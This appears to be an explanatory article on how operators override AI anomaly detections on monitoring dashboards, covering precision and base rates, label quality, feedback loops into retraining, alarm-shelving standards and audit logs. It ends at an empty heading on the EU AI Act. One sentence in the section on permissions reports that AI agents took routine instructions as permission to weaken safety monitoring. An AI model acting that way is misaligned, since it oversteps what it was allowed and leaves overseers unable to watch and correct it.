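# Operator override of AI-detected anomalies: correction, authorisation and feedback loops in monitoring dashboards

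## What does it mean to override a detected anomaly?

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for stretches of data that depart from normal behaviour. Factories, hospitals, data centres and vehicle fleets run it on their sensor readings, and staff usually see the results on a monitoring dashboard, which shows the raw measurements beside the model's output. A detection is a stretch of data that the model has labelled anomalous. Many dashboards let the operator on duty override the model by rejecting a detection, editing it, or adding an event that the model missed. An override changes the record at once, and it may later change the model too, because engineers can use operators' corrections as training data for the next version.

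### From measurements to a flag

A detector first gives each stretch of data an anomaly score, which rises as the data look less normal, and then compares that score with a threshold. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes the second step as a rule that flags time t if s(t) > τ, where s(t) is the score and τ is the threshold. One simple way to set τ is to add a fixed number of standard deviations to the mean. A lower threshold catches more real faults but also flags more normal data.

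The scores come from quite different calculations. *Sintel* (Alnegheimish, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline in which a neural network learns to predict the next values of a signal, and the software flags intervals where the error, the gap between the predicted and real values, is too high. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes TAMIS, a system that checks production forecasts for the coming day at EDF, the French electricity producer. TAMIS reduces the day's 48 half-hourly values to 20 features, such as the maximum, the largest jump between neighbouring values and the number of missing values. It compares these with three years of history and returns one score between 0 and 1 for the whole day.

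Both methods measure how unusual the data are, not whether anything is wrong. Liu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2021), who spent three years working with satellite engineers, note in *MTV* that a healthy satellite's signals may look odd when it passes through an eclipse. Manoeuvres and mode switches have the same effect. In bank fraud detection, *From Explanation to Action* (Ding, Seleznev and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the spike in sales at Christmas. Conversely, Alnegheimish and colleagues found that a lunar eclipse could leave a normal shape in the telemetry, yet the engineers wanted it marked for future reference. An operator who knows the manoeuvre schedule has information that the model never received, which is the basic reason for letting people override it.

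### An invented pump monitor

In an invented example, a system monitors about fourteen pumps and divides a month of their readings into 10,100 hourly windows. A pump has a fault in 100 of these windows, and the other 10,000 are normal. The model flags 80 of the faulty windows and 500 of the normal ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
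| Total | 580 | 9,520 | 10,100 |

The 500 flags raised when nothing was wrong are false alarms. The 20 real faults that the model did not flag are missed anomalies. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that the model flags, here 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of real faults that the model flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 580, or 14%.

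A 5% error rate sounds respectable, and 14% precision sounds dreadful, but they describe the same model. The link between them is the base rate, the share of all windows that contain a fault. With base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Normal windows outnumber faulty ones here by a hundred to one, so even a small fraction of the normal windows outnumbers the faulty ones. To make half of the flags right without losing any recall, the engineers would have to cut false alarms from 500 to 80, a false positive rate of 0.8%. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) makes the same point about computer networks, where the volume of traffic turns a small false alarm rate into a huge number of alerts, each of which an analyst has to examine.

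People also use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false, which is 86% for the pumps. In this sense, *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites rates of 86% to 99% for clinical monitoring systems, which puts the invented pump monitor at the better end of that range. For the paper's own method, the share of alerts that were true ranged from 25% for weaker alerts to 66% for stronger ones. Rates can be far worse in computer security. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite one security operations centre, the office where analysts watch an organisation's networks, that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks.

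### What the operator can do

The pump monitor raises about 19 flags a day, close to the 20 or so daily alarms that the satellite team handled. Faced with one of them, an operator has several options:

- confirm the detection;
- reject it, for example because the vibration came from a planned valve test;
- change its type or severity, say from bearing wear to a faulty sensor, or from urgent to routine;
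- move its start or end;
- add an event that the model did not flag at all.

A confirmation is not an override because it leaves the model's output unchanged. The other actions are overrides, but they correct different errors, and some are much easier than others. Rejecting a detection takes one click on something already on the screen. Moving the start of a fault back by two hours changes two windows from normal to faulty, though it looks like a minor adjustment. Adding a missed fault is the hardest, because the 20 missed faults are among 9,520 unflagged windows, or one in every 476, and nothing on the screen draws attention to them.

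Operators can usually also defer the decision. Liu and colleagues' dashboard lets users tag an event as normal, a problem, or something to investigate. When six satellite experts tried the Sintel framework on 16 real signals, they tagged 110 events, judging 52.7% normal, confirming 11 as anomalies, adding 6 by hand and leaving the remainder, about a third, for further investigation. The sample is small and comes from one company, but the experts clearly did not confirm most events as anomalies.

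Many overrides adjust a verdict without reversing it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed analysts in a university's security operations centre who worked with an AI agent. The agent investigated alerts and drafted a report on each, with a verdict of benign, uncertain or malicious. The analysts kept the agent's verdict on 72 of 108 tickets. Most of the disagreement came from the 40 alerts that the agent called uncertain, 26 of which the analysts closed as benign. They contradicted the agent outright on only seven tickets. On 34 tickets they struck out the action it had recommended, often while keeping most of its analysis. The agent investigated alerts that detectors had already raised, and analysts chose which tickets to give it, so these proportions do not transfer to a setting such as a pump room, though a similar variety of partial overrides probably occurs there.

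### One click, two effects

An override immediately changes the record and the response. If the pump operator rejects a flag, the alarm clears and no crew goes out. The override also affects the model later if engineers use the stored verdict to build the next version.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its general framework for human oversight. Real-time oversight acts on single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient. Systemic oversight acts on the system itself, as when a designer notices over many cases that a model's performance has drifted and retrains it. The framework treats these as separate layers with separate duties, although one person may work in both.

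A single click on a dashboard can both record a decision about an alert and provide data for improving the detector. EDF's experts receive a daily report of the most abnormal forecasts and validate or reject each alert, because they need to know whether to rely on that day's figures. Their verdicts also build up a labelled dataset for retraining, which means fitting the model again on data that includes those verdicts. This dataset matters most at a new production unit, which has no labelled history of its own. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) lists alternatives to retraining, including adjusting the threshold and directly editing the stored examples of normality.

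Each verdict can matter a lot in the second role because anomalies are rare. EDF's annotators labelled 6,931 days by hand and found 376 anomalies. The set for thermal plants has 578 labelled days and only 12 anomalies, so one wrongly rejected alert there would remove a twelfth of the model's examples of anomalies.

The two roles also require different judgements. For today's response, the operator only has to decide whether anyone needs to act. A pump operator may sensibly reject a flag because the bearing is already on Monday's repair list, but that rejection is wrong as a training example because the bearing really is failing.

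### Why the operator's label is not ground truth

The operator label is the verdict stored after the operator acts. Ground truth is what actually happened, established independently of the model and the operator's reaction to it. For a pump, that might mean opening the casing and looking at the bearing. People rarely do this for a flag they have just rejected, so the label is often used as ground truth by default.

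"Reject" can mean several things, which is one source of trouble. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives* (2022), interviewed security practitioners about their alarms and found that most of the supposed false positives were "benign triggers", true alarms with a legitimate explanation, which analysts might choose to ignore. In the security centre that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U cite, 49% of alerts were benign triggers. A dashboard with a single reject button records these alerts, where the detector worked as built, together with the detector's real mistakes.

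An override can also reflect a difference in judgement. In all seven of the outright conflicts in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the agent's draft called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Only one was a clear error by the agent. The other six could reasonably have gone either way, and in four of those the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analyst saw nothing left to do. Counting every override as a model error would have put all seven down to the agent. Agreement is no more reliable as evidence of the agent's accuracy, because the analysts had used the agent before giving their own verdicts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict against contrary evidence or one's own better judgement, could have led them to agree with it.

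Even careful annotation outside the control room leaves some doubt. Yang and colleagues point out that the start and end of an anomaly are often ambiguous and that annotators disagree.

Sometimes the operator is wrong to override an alarm. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* summarises the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of an oil pipeline that burst at Marshall, Michigan, on 25 July 2010. According to the board's full account, software that compared the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it raised a severe leak alarm within about five minutes. The analyst on duty attributed it to column separation, a vapour bubble in the line. The next morning the staff restarted the pipeline, received more leak alarms, and shut it down. When a shift lead asked whether the alarm was valid, a second analyst said it was "false" because the software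 was unreliable during column separation, and the staff started the pipeline once more. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the 843,444 gallons that escaped. The control centre learned of the rupture more than 17 hours after it happened, from a gas utility worker who had seen oil on the ground.

The investigators blamed inadequate training and other organisational failures, not just one analyst's mistake. The alarm came from a volume calculation, and no system was being retrained on the staff's verdicts, so the case shows only the immediate effect of an override. But a system that stored those verdicts as labels would have labelled the data pattern of a real rupture as normal.

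### The power to reject and the habit of rejecting

The pump crew still needs the reject button. Without it, they would have to treat all 580 flags as faults and carry out 500 pointless inspections a month. More likely, they would stop looking at the dashboard and miss the 80 real faults.

But the same figures make a careless operator look accurate. An operator who rejects every flag without looking is right 500 times out of 580, or 86% of the time, while dismissing every fault that the model caught. A supervisor who spot-checks five of those rejections has nearly an even chance of finding no mistake.

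Such a habit can also become a standing rule. In security monitoring, an analyst who is tired of a noisy detection rule can write an exclusion, an instruction not to alert in certain circumstances, which in effect rejects future detections in advance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Individually, the exclusions tended to make sense. One stopped the alerts that went off whenever Microsoft's Defender software upgraded itself. But while someone has to deal with the noise when it appears, nobody is responsible for removing the exclusion later. Anyone can read these hand-written rules, but if a model retrained on careless rejections came to miss the same kinds of anomaly, the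 cause would be much harder to find in its parameters.

If the pump operators judge all 580 flags correctly, retraining receives 500 normal windows that the old model mistook for faults and 80 confirmed faults, which is the material it needs. If they instead reject half of the real faults along with the false alarms, 40 faults enter the training data as normal. The next model will then tend to give similar faults lower scores, so fewer of them will reach an operator who could correct the error. This would be a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs influence the labels used to train its next version. Overrides can therefore improve or worsen the next model, depending on how accurately operators judge the flags.

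## How do dashboards show a detection and take the operator's correction?

An operator needs data to check a detection against, and a button or tool that fits the error to correct it. Dashboards differ widely in both. The simplest send a chat message with a few buttons, while the most elaborate let an analyst correct hundreds of cases at once.

### What the operator sees

*Anomaly Detection in a Large-scale Cloud Platform* (Islam, Pourmajidi and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairly simple monitor for response times in the web console of IBM's cloud. The console consists of nearly 100 small services running in ten data centres. Every five minutes, a neural network checks the newest data against patterns from roughly the past month. If the data look unusual enough, the operations team gets a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, with a count of the abnormal measurements in each group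 of components. A link opens a report that plots those measurements over the last 48 hours, including the raw data points, with the suspicious hour at the right-hand edge.

The two days of history let an engineer check the flag by eye. In one example, requests to a service had always come in single spikes, but during the flagged hour they came continuously. The engineer can see that change without understanding the network's score. But a job that runs only on Sundays would look new on a 48-hour plot.

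Sintel, the framework that the satellite engineers tried, lets experts view a signal at several levels of aggregation and compare it with other signals. Aggregation replaces many readings with a summary, such as an hourly average, and can itself create anomalies. An average of three readings varies more than an average of sixty, so it can look anomalous even if no single reading is odd. The satellite experts told Alnegheimish and colleagues that some of the model's detections were artefacts of aggregation. They would have had trouble noticing this with only the aggregated signal on screen. Previously, the team listed suspicious intervals in spreadsheets and opened the signals separately in MATLAB, a programming environment, although each spacecraft has about 37,000 signals.

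Some dashboards also explain the detection. *AEGIS* (Kim, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from the South Korean company LG that shows live anomaly scores and posts each alert in a chat window. If an expert asks about a detection, the software uses a method called SHAP to calculate how much each measurement contributed to the score. A language model then writes an answer using these contributions and basic statistics from the database. In an example from the company post *[AAAI 2026] AEGIS* (Kim, 2026), a temperature sensor reads 85 degrees against an average of 70, and the answer identifies this sensor as the likely cause of the malfunction.

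The answer helps the operator choose which plot to open, but its conclusion goes too far. A reading above the average explains why the score rose but does not show that anything is broken. The operator would also need to know how widely the temperature normally varies. Kim notes in the same post that 80 degrees may be normal in one process and a serious anomaly in another. Kim and colleagues report no user study, so it is unclear whether such answers improve experts' judgement, and a fluent explanation may just make experts more likely to agree with the model.

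A little evidence suggests that people prefer plain plots. Ding and colleagues tested ALARM, their tool for investigating anomalies, with three fraud analysts at the American bank Capital One. All three relied mostly on simple histograms and density plots, and found the map of grouped anomalies and the automatically chosen scatter plots too complex.

### Correcting a single event

In Sintel, each detection is an event with a start and an end. An expert can confirm, change or remove an event, or create a new one. A discussion panel lets colleagues comment on an event or dispute its status. The satellite team had often discussed odd events but had never collected them. Alnegheimish and colleagues observe that people soon forget how they reached a decision.

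The option to create events proved important because the model had missed 27 of the 110 events that the six experts tagged. Some commercial tools also offer this option. Virtana's *Anomaly Labels*, a guide to software that monitors computing systems, describes how users can label a missed anomaly on a component as well as a false alarm.

But experts have to find the missed events first. AEGIS helps by recommending the samples on which the model is least certain. It estimates uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same data through a neural network several times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and measures how much the results vary. This directs experts to borderline cases but does little to help them find the most worrying missed anomalies, which are faults that the model confidently scores as normal on every run.

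### Correcting many events at once

Many detections are similar, and correcting them one by one is slow. *A Reliable Framework for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Deng, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents HILAD, an interface for correcting whole groups at once. It also lets users correct a model that detects a real anomaly for the wrong reason, which they can't do with a reject button. In one example from a Mars rover's sensors, the model correctly classified a sequence as anomalous but relied on a stretch where nothing unusual happened. Such a model may fail when the irrelevant pattern is absent.

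HILAD marks the moments that most influenced each verdict. It then groups sequences that have similar data and similar marks, and shows one summary picture per group. The user proceeds as follows:

1. Open a group and check whether the marks fall on the abnormal part of the data.
2. Label the group "spurious" or correct, which gives every sequence in it the same label.
3. Look through the individual sequences and change the label of any exceptions.
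4. Review the software's estimates for the other groups, then press Retrain.

The estimate for an unlabelled group c is a weighted average over its neighbours j:

S(c) = Σ A(c, j) S(j) / Σ A(c, j),

where S is 1 for spurious and 0 for correct, and A(c, j) measures how similar the two groups are. If a group's similarity is 0.8 to a spurious neighbour and 0.2 to a correct one, its score is 0.8. The user can sort the groups by this score and check the most suspicious ones first.

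Deng and colleagues tested HILAD with 15 graduate students on two sets of 1,000 examples, one from the Mars rover and one from a simulated system that removes carbon dioxide from spacecraft air. Each student tried three versions of the interface: one with only the Retrain button, one that allowed labels for whole groups, and the full interface, which also allowed exceptions. On the rover data, the full interface produced better models than every alternative on accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Group labels alone produced models no better than those from altering the same sequences at random points, except on F1. On the simulated data, the full interface again produced the best accuracy, precision and F1, but not the best recall.

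The exceptions therefore mattered a lot, at least on the rover data. It is less clear how much of the benefit would carry over to a control room, because the participants were students, the correct labels were already known, and 40% of the rover sequences and 20% of the simulated ones were anomalous, compared with 1% of the windows in the invented pump monitor.

ALARM also groups similar detections, but the analyst's correction is a rule for catching future cases. The software proposes up to three rules for a group, and the analyst can adjust them with sliders and menus or write a new one. The screen shows each version's coverage (the share of the group's anomalies it catches) and purity (the share of normal cases it does not flag). Purity is one minus the false positive rate, so a rule with 99% purity would still flag 100 of the pump monitor's normal windows a month.

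The three Capital One analysts wrote a rule for a cluster of simulated fraud, first with their usual tools, such as Excel and SQL, in about eight minutes, and then with ALARM in about six. Practice may explain part of the time saved, since ALARM always came second. The rules were of similar quality, though the usual tools gave higher coverage because they allowed "either/or" conditions. The analysts also worked on 374 real card transactions, 82 of them fraudulent or attempted fraud, for which the bank already had a rule. All three improved that rule's purity, in about six minutes on average, and only one lost a little coverage. With only three analysts, these results are encouraging at most. The analysts wanted to split and merge the groups themselves, which fits the HILAD finding that automatic groups need adjusting.

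AEGIS offers a faster but riskier method, in which an expert types an instruction such as "label samples with an ambient temperature above 35 as anomalies". The software retrieves the matching records and changes their labels once the expert confirms. One instruction can relabel thousands of records. Because this example uses only ambient temperature, it could label many healthy machines as faulty in the training data during a hot summer. The confirmation step prevents this only if the expert examines the records.

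### What a rejection means

A plain choice between accept and reject loses the operator's reason. Under each alert, IBM's monitor has four buttons:

- "Anomaly", for one that affects a client;
- "Anomaly but no impact";
- "Not an anomaly";
- "I am not sure".

An engineer with only two buttons would probably reject an anomaly that had no impact, even though the detector had correctly found behaviour that was absent from the previous month's data. With the fourth button, the engineer doesn't have to guess, which keeps guesses out of the labels. Team members can answer more than once, which helps when the effect on clients only becomes clear later.

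For the pump monitor, at least four situations could lead an operator to press "reject", and each calls for a different response.

| Reason for the rejection | What should change |
|---|---|
| This vibration is ordinary for the pump | The model, which needs the window as a normal example |
| A planned valve test caused the vibration | The model's inputs, which should include the test schedule |
| The sensor has come loose | The sensor, and engineers should leave the window out of training |
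| The bearing is failing, but its repair is booked for Monday | The alert, which can stay silent until Monday while the window keeps its fault label |

The model should learn that the window is normal only in the first situation. Suppose that 30 of the 80 real faults flagged in a month are in bearings already on the repair list. The operator sensibly rejects those 30 flags along with 500 false alarms. Although 94% of the 530 rejections concern normal windows, the training data now label 30 of the 80 faults the model caught as normal. This happens because the operator has to use the same button to report whether the pump is faulty and whether anyone needs to act.

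Commercial products have started to separate these questions. Anodot, a monitoring company, advises users who mark an alert as "not interesting" to give a reason: no business impact, incorrect data, or not an anomaly. Once an alert has received enough feedback, the software suggests changes to the alert's settings. Changing the settings is a sensible way to handle real but unimportant anomalies, because a team can stop the alerts without teaching the model that the data were normal. Sifflet's *Incident Management & Feedback Loop Revamp* announces a design with two statuses, one for training the model and one for resolving the incident. With a similar design, the pump operator could close the alert and still record a failing bearing.

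Extra buttons help only if people use them carefully. Islam and colleagues found that practitioners have no time for detailed labelling and are sometimes unaware that a problem exists. The paper says the feedback improves the models, but does not describe a separate use for each of the four answers. A team that treats "no impact" and "not an anomaly" alike during retraining gains nothing from asking operators to distinguish between them.

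### Where an anomaly starts and ends

An operator who correctly identifies a fault may still mark the wrong hours. Alamir and Dion (2024) point out in *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* that operators tend to label a machine as anomalous from when they discover a fault until the crew repairs it. The fault may not be visible in the data throughout that period. A defective brake, for example, shows up only when the machine brakes.

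The labelled start of a fault is often wrong too. Operators may notice a fault only when its effects become obvious, or at the next inspection round. If the model detects it sooner, the early detections count as false alarms and lower the model's score, because those hours are still labelled "normal".

In a hypothetical case, a pump's bearing starts to vibrate abnormally at 02:00. The operator notices at 08:00 and stops the pump at 12:00, and the crew finishes the repair at 20:00.

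| Hours | Pump | Fault visible in the data? | Operator label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00–08:00 | Running | Yes | Normal |
| 08:00–12:00 | Running | Yes | Anomalous |
| 12:00–20:00 | Stopped | No | Anomalous |

A perfect detector would flag the ten hours from 02:00 to noon. Only four of those hours fall within the operator's label, so the detector's measured precision is 40%. The label covers twelve hours, so the detector's measured recall is 33%. Retraining on this label would be worse than misjudging the detector, because it would present six hours of early warning signs as normal and eight hours of a stationary pump as examples of a bearing fault.

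The choice of metric can hide the problem. Alnegheimish and colleagues describe one metric that weights every stretch by its duration, which would give the poor scores above. Another would give the detector a perfect score because it counts an anomaly as found if the detection overlaps it at any point, on the grounds that an expert who receives an imprecise alarm will probably discover the rest. The second metric is fair if the purpose is to get someone to look at the pump, but the labels are still wrong when engineers use them for training.

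Sintel's editable intervals let the operator move the start back to 02:00 once the cause is known. The end is harder to set, because the maintenance department has a legitimate use for the whole period until repair. A dashboard could store two intervals, one for when the machine was faulty and another for when the fault was visible in the data. Alamir and Dion favour carefully relabelling the specific window after each alarm so that the model can incorporate the correction.

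### How much detail to ask for

More detailed corrections take more effort, and Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*. Participants watched short video clips and checked a written description of each. One group answered yes or no, another selected the words that were wrong, a third replaced those words, and a fourth could write freely. They reviewed up to 100 clips in 30 minutes. Half of the descriptions were correct, and the rest had one or more errors. The researchers excluded 13 people for poor work and analysed how the other 136, whose median age was 20, responded to the descriptions that contained errors.

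Yes/no answers were the fastest, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and writing free text took longest, with no significant difference between them. An answer's quality score was the share of a description's parts, such as the person, action and object, that the participant handled correctly, except that yes/no answers scored 1 or 0. Free text had the highest average quality, and the other three methods did not differ significantly. Part of that lead comes from the scoring, which gave extra credit for accurate details that a yes/no answer cannot contain.

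Free text lost its advantage in the final quarter of the session, when people wrote faster and the quality of what they wrote fell below that of selecting or replacing words. If this can happen within half an hour, a text box on every alert seems a poor idea for a control room shift.

The researchers then used the feedback to train two models that judge whether a description matches a video.

| Feedback used | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
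|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes/no | 80% | 65% |
| Selecting wrong words | 80% | 57% |
| Replacing wrong words | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Yes/no answers provided much of the improvement with the least effort. Marking which words were wrong took longer and helped no more than yes/no answers, perhaps because people disagreed about which words were wrong. Marking the hours of an anomaly may have the same weakness.

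These accuracy figures are unreliable, and they do not transfer to sensor data. The test set had only ten clips, and the models' prompts included the participant's feedback, so the scores partly reflect how well a model could use that feedback as a hint. The findings on effort and fatigue are more relevant to dashboards, although the participants were students working for course credit and had no stake in the model.

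Shahriari and colleagues also tried to get detailed feedback from the shorter answers by having a language model turn them into full sentences. When participants had supplied the right answer by replacing words, this raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%. With yes/no answers, the language model had to invent what was wrong with the description, and accuracy fell from 65% to 26%. A plant that stores only "reject" would have the same problem if it later used a language model to fill in the operators' reasons.

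## Who may change a detection, and what must be recorded?

When a pump operator presses "reject", the software can change the record for that hour, suppress similar future alarms, and pass the corrected label on as training data. Each action needs its own permission, because a mistake in one can do far more damage than in another.

Many systems combine different kinds of override. WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving and suppression*, part of the manual for a control-room product, describes a single permission, "Acknowledge", that lets a user temporarily hide an alarm, suppress it or take it out of service. Anyone allowed to mark an alarm as seen can therefore also take it out of service. The verdicts of EDF's experts combine correction with training, and exclusions in security monitoring combine correction with silencing.

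### Correcting, silencing and training

In the invented pump monitor, some changes carry much more risk than others. Rejecting one flag affects one hour of one pump. Silencing a pump for a month hides about 41 flags on average, nearly six of them real faults, while an eight-hour silence hides only about half a flag. These averages probably understate the danger, because operators silence the pumps that raise the most alarms, and a failing pump is likely to be among them. A wrong training label can affect all fourteen pumps, and its only visible effect may be a slightly lower score months later.

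A workable division for the pump monitor might look like this:

| | Correct one event | Silence future alarms | Approve a label for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Operator on shift | Operator for up to one shift, engineer for longer | Engineer responsible for the model |
| Second approval | Only for critical alarms | For critical alarms and all extensions | Always, from someone who knows the pumps |
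| Reason | One choice from a short list | The same list, plus the repair or test that will end the silence | Evidence for the label, such as an inspection report |
| Expiry | None for a verdict, but "not sure" comes back next shift | Automatic | A review date, or the pump's next overhaul |

Operators get the most freedom over individual events because they have the least time to decide and know the most about what is happening. Training labels are less urgent. If engineers retrain the model once a month, a label can wait days for a second opinion without delaying the retraining.

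The reason code also has a different use in each column. In the event record, it lets the next shift see why the alarm went away. For a silenced alarm, it shows when the silence can end. For training, engineers use it to decide whether to include the window and how to label it.

A training label may need an expiry date, even though the event it describes does not change, because vibration that was normal for an old pump may be a sign of trouble in its replacement. Engineers also need technical checks on the labels they admit, not just rules about who may admit them.

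Software agents need the same limits. According to ABC News, in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. An agent that drafts verdicts on alerts, like the one in the university security centre, should be allowed to silence alarms or approve training labels only if someone has explicitly authorised it to.

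### How industrial plants manage ordinary alarms

Plants had to decide who may silence an alarm long before they used machine learning. An ordinary alarm goes off when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, so a badly chosen limit can set it off all day. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), a guideline for offshore oil and gas installations, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. Operators will probably abandon the alarm system if there are more than ten alarms a minute during a major upset.

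Operators need to be able to hide, or "shelve", an alarm that is only a nuisance. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published the main standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. Its international counterpart is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), now in its second edition. Both standards require control systems to offer shelving, according to exida's *The Alarm Shelving eBook*. Sands (2020), co-chair of the ISA-18.2 committee, recalls in *ISA-18.2, Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* that suppliers have improved their products since the ISA standard came out, for example by adding shelving.

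As instrumentation.co.za's *Yokogawa's alarm shelving capability* (2018) explains, the standards distinguish three ways to suppress an alarm:

- Shelving: the operator hides the alarm for a limited time, and the system brings it back. This suits a sensor that keeps triggering overnight until a technician can look at it.
- Suppression by design: the software hides the alarm in certain plant conditions, such as a low-flow alarm while the pump is switched off.
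- Out of service: staff suppress the alarm, usually by hand, for a reason such as maintenance.

A shelved alarm remains visible on a separate list and returns automatically. If someone disables an alarm instead, staff must track it outside the control system, and if they forget, it may never come back. Exclusions in security rules have the same weakness.

In Rubicon Water's *Shelving and Unshelving Alarms*, a guide to software from a water-control company, users need a special role to shelve an alarm and must say for how long. The software continues to detect the problem while the alarm is shelved. If the alarm is still active when the period ends, the software sends the notifications immediately. Rubicon Water's *Shelving and Unshelving Alarms in the Alarm List* adds that extensions count from the time of the first shelving. With a twelve-hour limit, an operator who shelves an alarm at 06:00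 and extends it at 14:00 still gets it back by 18:00. Without this rule, successive shifts could keep an alarm silenced indefinitely without anyone deciding to silence it permanently.

Under the Norwegian guideline, operators should be able to modify non-critical alarms easily, but changes to critical alarms should require special authorisation. Operators should not be able to change any alarm's priority. Before a change takes effect, the system should prompt for the person responsible, the reason and, if the change is temporary, its expected duration. This is a simple form of management of change, the practice of reviewing and documenting each alteration to a plant. Where alarm settings change from one operator to the next, Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) attributes this to a lack of management of change.

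Two of the guideline's rules apply almost unchanged to AI detections. First, a suppressed alarm should disappear only from the main display and remain available in detailed displays and the log, where investigators may need it. Second, software must not suppress an alarm based on an unreliable signal. If the pump monitor ignored vibration whenever a switch indicated that the pump was off, a switch stuck in that position would hide every fault.

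Plants also check how people use these powers. IEC 62682 has separate clauses on shelving records, unauthorised suppression, management of change and audits, and a separate treatment of shelving for "highly managed" alarms, a class with stricter rules. *Unlock the Full Potential of Alarm Management* lists a 2022 technical report on monitoring and auditing among ISA's current documents. Yokogawa's article suggests tracking how often and how long operators shelve each alarm, and cites an industry recommendation to keep fewer than 30 alarms shelved. The Norwegian guideline treats frequent shelving as a sign that the alarm itself needs fixing. For the pump monitor, repeated shelving of one pump could point to a loose sensor or a model that has not learned that pump's normal behaviour.

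This older practice gives much less guidance on training data. No heading in the contents of IEC 62682 mentions retraining a model. Management of change is the nearest equivalent, but it works best when a reviewer can compare an old limit with a new one. A reviewer who approves 500 new labels can't tell from the labels how they will change the model.

The word "override" can also be confusing, because in the Norwegian guideline it means disabling the signal that would carry out a particular shutdown action. This can be far more dangerous than rejecting a model's detection, and under the guideline all such overrides should be listed with who set each one, when, why and for how long. A plant that already uses the word this way should choose a different label for its dashboard button.

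### A log entry for one rejected alarm

Suppose the monitor flags pump 7 during the night, and the operator rejects the flag because of a planned valve test. The full entry, after several people have added to it, might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw data | Pump 7, 14 March, 03:00–04:00, with a link to the original vibration and temperature readings |
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Score | 0.83 |
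| Threshold | 0.70 |
| Displayed to the operator | Hourly averages for the last 48 hours and the message "possible bearing wear" |
| Operator and time | Operator 12, 04:06 |
| Action and reason | Rejected, "planned test" |
| Reviewer | Maintenance engineer, 15 March: the test was on pump 8. Label changed to "unresolved", inspection ordered |
| Inspection | 18 March: worn bearing |
| Used in training | Held back until 18 March, then used as a fault for version 3.3 |

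The entry links to the original readings so that the reviewer can rule out an artefact of averaging.

The score means little without the model version and the threshold. Version 3.3 might give the same hour a score of 0.91. If engineers had raised the threshold to 0.85 the week before, version 3.2 would have triggered no alarm. The log should store the threshold separately from the model version because engineers can change the threshold without retraining the model.

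Recording what the screen displayed helps the reviewer judge the mistake fairly. Operator 12 knew that a test was due but could not see which pump it involved, so the best remedy may be to show the test schedule beside the plot. This field also records that the operator had already read the model's suggestion, so a confirmation would have been weaker evidence.

The recorded time shows how long the operator took, here six minutes from the end of the flagged hour. The Norwegian guideline treats response times that are too short or too long as a sign that people are not using the alarm system as intended. Twelve rejections within a minute at the end of a shift would suggest that someone was clearing the screen.

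The maintenance engineer could check the reason against the test schedule. The last field records the model version that used the label. If the technicians later find that they inspected the wrong pump, the engineers can identify every version trained on the incorrect label.

A log this detailed also monitors the staff. An operator who expects managers to use it against them may confirm every flag to protect themselves, which would also spoil the labels. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide to complying with EU rules, recommends logging users' changes and defining who can see the logs. A plant could let reviewers see operator numbers and give names only to people investigating a serious incident.

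### Why the original detection must stay

Each person who dealt with pump 7 added to the entry, and nobody erased the detection or the operator's first verdict. That makes the entry an audit trail, a record of who changed what, when and why that preserves the original. VTScada's *Shelve Alarms* shows a simple real example, in which one line of the alarm history records a tank-level alarm and another, time-stamped several seconds later, records that someone shelved it.

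If a rejection deletes the detection, the plant can no longer measure how well the model works. Suppose again that the operators reject 500 false alarms and 30 real faults whose repairs are already on the list, and confirm the other 50 flags. Deleting the rejected detections leaves only the 50 correct flags, so the model appears to have a precision of 100% when its real precision is 14%. It also removes the record of the 30 faults, which is the evidence that the operators' labels need correcting.

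Engineers also need the original labels to restore records if a typed instruction on LG's platform wrongly relabels thousands of them. And they need to distinguish a window whose flag someone reviewed and rejected from one that the model never flagged and nobody checked, since both may be labelled "normal".

Accident investigators also need a record of dismissed alarms. After the Michigan pipeline spill, they had to work out when each alarm sounded and how the staff interpreted it. If the control room's software had removed every alarm that an analyst called false, the most important part of that sequence would have been missing.

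### What the EU AI Act requires

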